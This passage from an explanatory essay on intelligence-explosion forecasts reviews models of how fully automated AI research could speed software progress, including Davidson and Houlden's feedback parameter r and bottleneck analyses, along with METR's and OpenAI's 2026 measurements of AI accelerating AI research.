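The adjustments are larger than the gap between the estimate of 1.2 and the threshold of 1, so we can't tell whether progress would accelerate. Davidson and Houlden use a range from 0.4 to 3.6 and put the chance of acceleration at about 60%.

Their model also needs a starting speed. They guess that fully automating AI research would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. Software has recently doubled about every three months, so it would then double in about 11 days. From there, each doubling time follows from the one before:

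next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(*p* × (1/*r* − 1))

Here *p* is about 0.3, well below 1, because researchers who work side by side duplicate one another's work and thinking can only partly replace experiments. Each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last if *r* is 1.2, and about 5% more if *r* is 0.8.

In the model, headroom affects progress through *r*, which falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits. If *r* starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 once software has used a sixth of its remaining doublings. By then, progress is only about 10% to 20% faster than at the start, depending on the headroom. So with the median values, most of the speed comes from the initial eightfold jump, not from the feedback loop. If the limits were far away, software would double about 19 times in the first year even with *r* at 0.8, compared with 4 times at the recent pace.

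More headroom matters most for the extreme outcomes. If software had no limit and *r* stayed at 1.2, each doubling would take less time than the last, and software would become infinitely good after 11 months. No real system can do that, so the distance to the limits determines how long runaway improvement can last.

Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with values drawn from their ranges. They conclude that there is about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. GPT-2 and ChatGPT were roughly three years apart. They say ten years of progress in one would require the limits to be more than ten orders of magnitude away and *r* to stay high until software got close to them. So if insects did show more headroom, the 20% estimate should rise more than the 60% one.

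The model assumes that computation stops growing, which makes the odds too low, and that nobody pauses for safety checks, which makes them too high. It also leaves out new kinds of AI. Davidson and Houlden say that fitting 30 years of progress into one year would take either 30 orders of magnitude of gains or a major paradigm change. A discovery like the one Byrnes expects could therefore bring much faster progress than their odds suggest.

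Other estimates of *r* are similar. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. But the paper lists several things that could slow it, including shortages of data and of computation for experiments, tasks that AI can't do, and training runs that take three months or more.

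*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models research as many tasks, where progress on one can't fully make up for a lack of progress on another, so the tasks AI can't do limit total output. In this model, if AI could do half of the tasks, even unlimited AI labor would raise research output only about sixfold. If it could do 90%, the ceiling would be about 370-fold. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires AI to take over new tasks quickly and to do the tasks it already performs with less and less computation.

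Tadepalli estimates a separate version of *r* for each requirement. It is 3.45 for taking over tasks, well above 1, but only 1.07 for efficiency, and both ranges of uncertainty extend below 1. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49% of the simulations. It occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The speed of efficiency progress is therefore the most useful thing to measure. Insects don't help with this, because even a perfect estimate of a bee brain's efficiency wouldn't show how much research it takes to double the efficiency of an AI model.

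Progress could also be slowed by the need for chips to run experiments. According to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), much depends on whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. If it can't, an intelligence explosion with a fixed number of chips is possible only if each advance makes the next so much easier that human researchers alone would already have set one off. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. The data suggest that an explosion is impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they have to.

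Early tests of ideas from insects would take unusually little compute. Carlsmith's $10,000 chip, at full speed, could train the image network from Shor's comparison in under a minute, so an AI system could try a huge number of small designs. But an advantage in a small network may disappear in a large one, and checking that takes a large cluster.

### How much AI has sped up its own development

AI already does part of the work that these models describe. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

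METR's central estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but calls that figure very uncertain. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

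If computation and software each used to supply half of overall progress, as Davidson and Houlden assume, and computation's contribution hasn't grown, then a doubling of overall progress would require software to improve about three times as fast as before. That is within their range of 2 to 32 times for full automation, although AI hasn't fully automated the research. The comparison is rough, because benchmark scores and doublings of software measure different things.

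The measured speed-up is still small compared with the share of coding that AI does. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the code Anthropic approved rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. If writing code had been the main constraint on research, progress should have sped up much more than twofold. The rest of the work, such as choosing experiments, waiting for results and interpreting them, seems to have become the bottleneck, as Tadepalli's model predicts.

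OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's AI agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task, at 79% for those that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% for those that involved writing code to run finished models. Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so agents would probably do worse on a random sample of research work. The most enthusiastic users spend up to $23,000 a day on agents, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

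Doubling a success rate in seven months is fast, but agents that reach 79% on one kind of task and 25% on another will probably take over research in stages. Each stage would speed up progress somewhat before the next arrived. On this evidence, a takeoff driven by feedback would start gradually, and outsiders with enough access could see it coming. It might still become very fast once few tasks were left for people.

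Neither report can rule out a discovery like the one Byrnes describes. He expects it to come from a small group whose work seems unimportant until shortly before it succeeds, so it wouldn't show up in measurements of the largest companies. But the reports weaken his assumption that language models will only ever be ordinary research tools. If agents keep getting better at research, they could look for new learning algorithms, including ones based on brains, and large companies with a lot of computing power would then be more likely to find one first.
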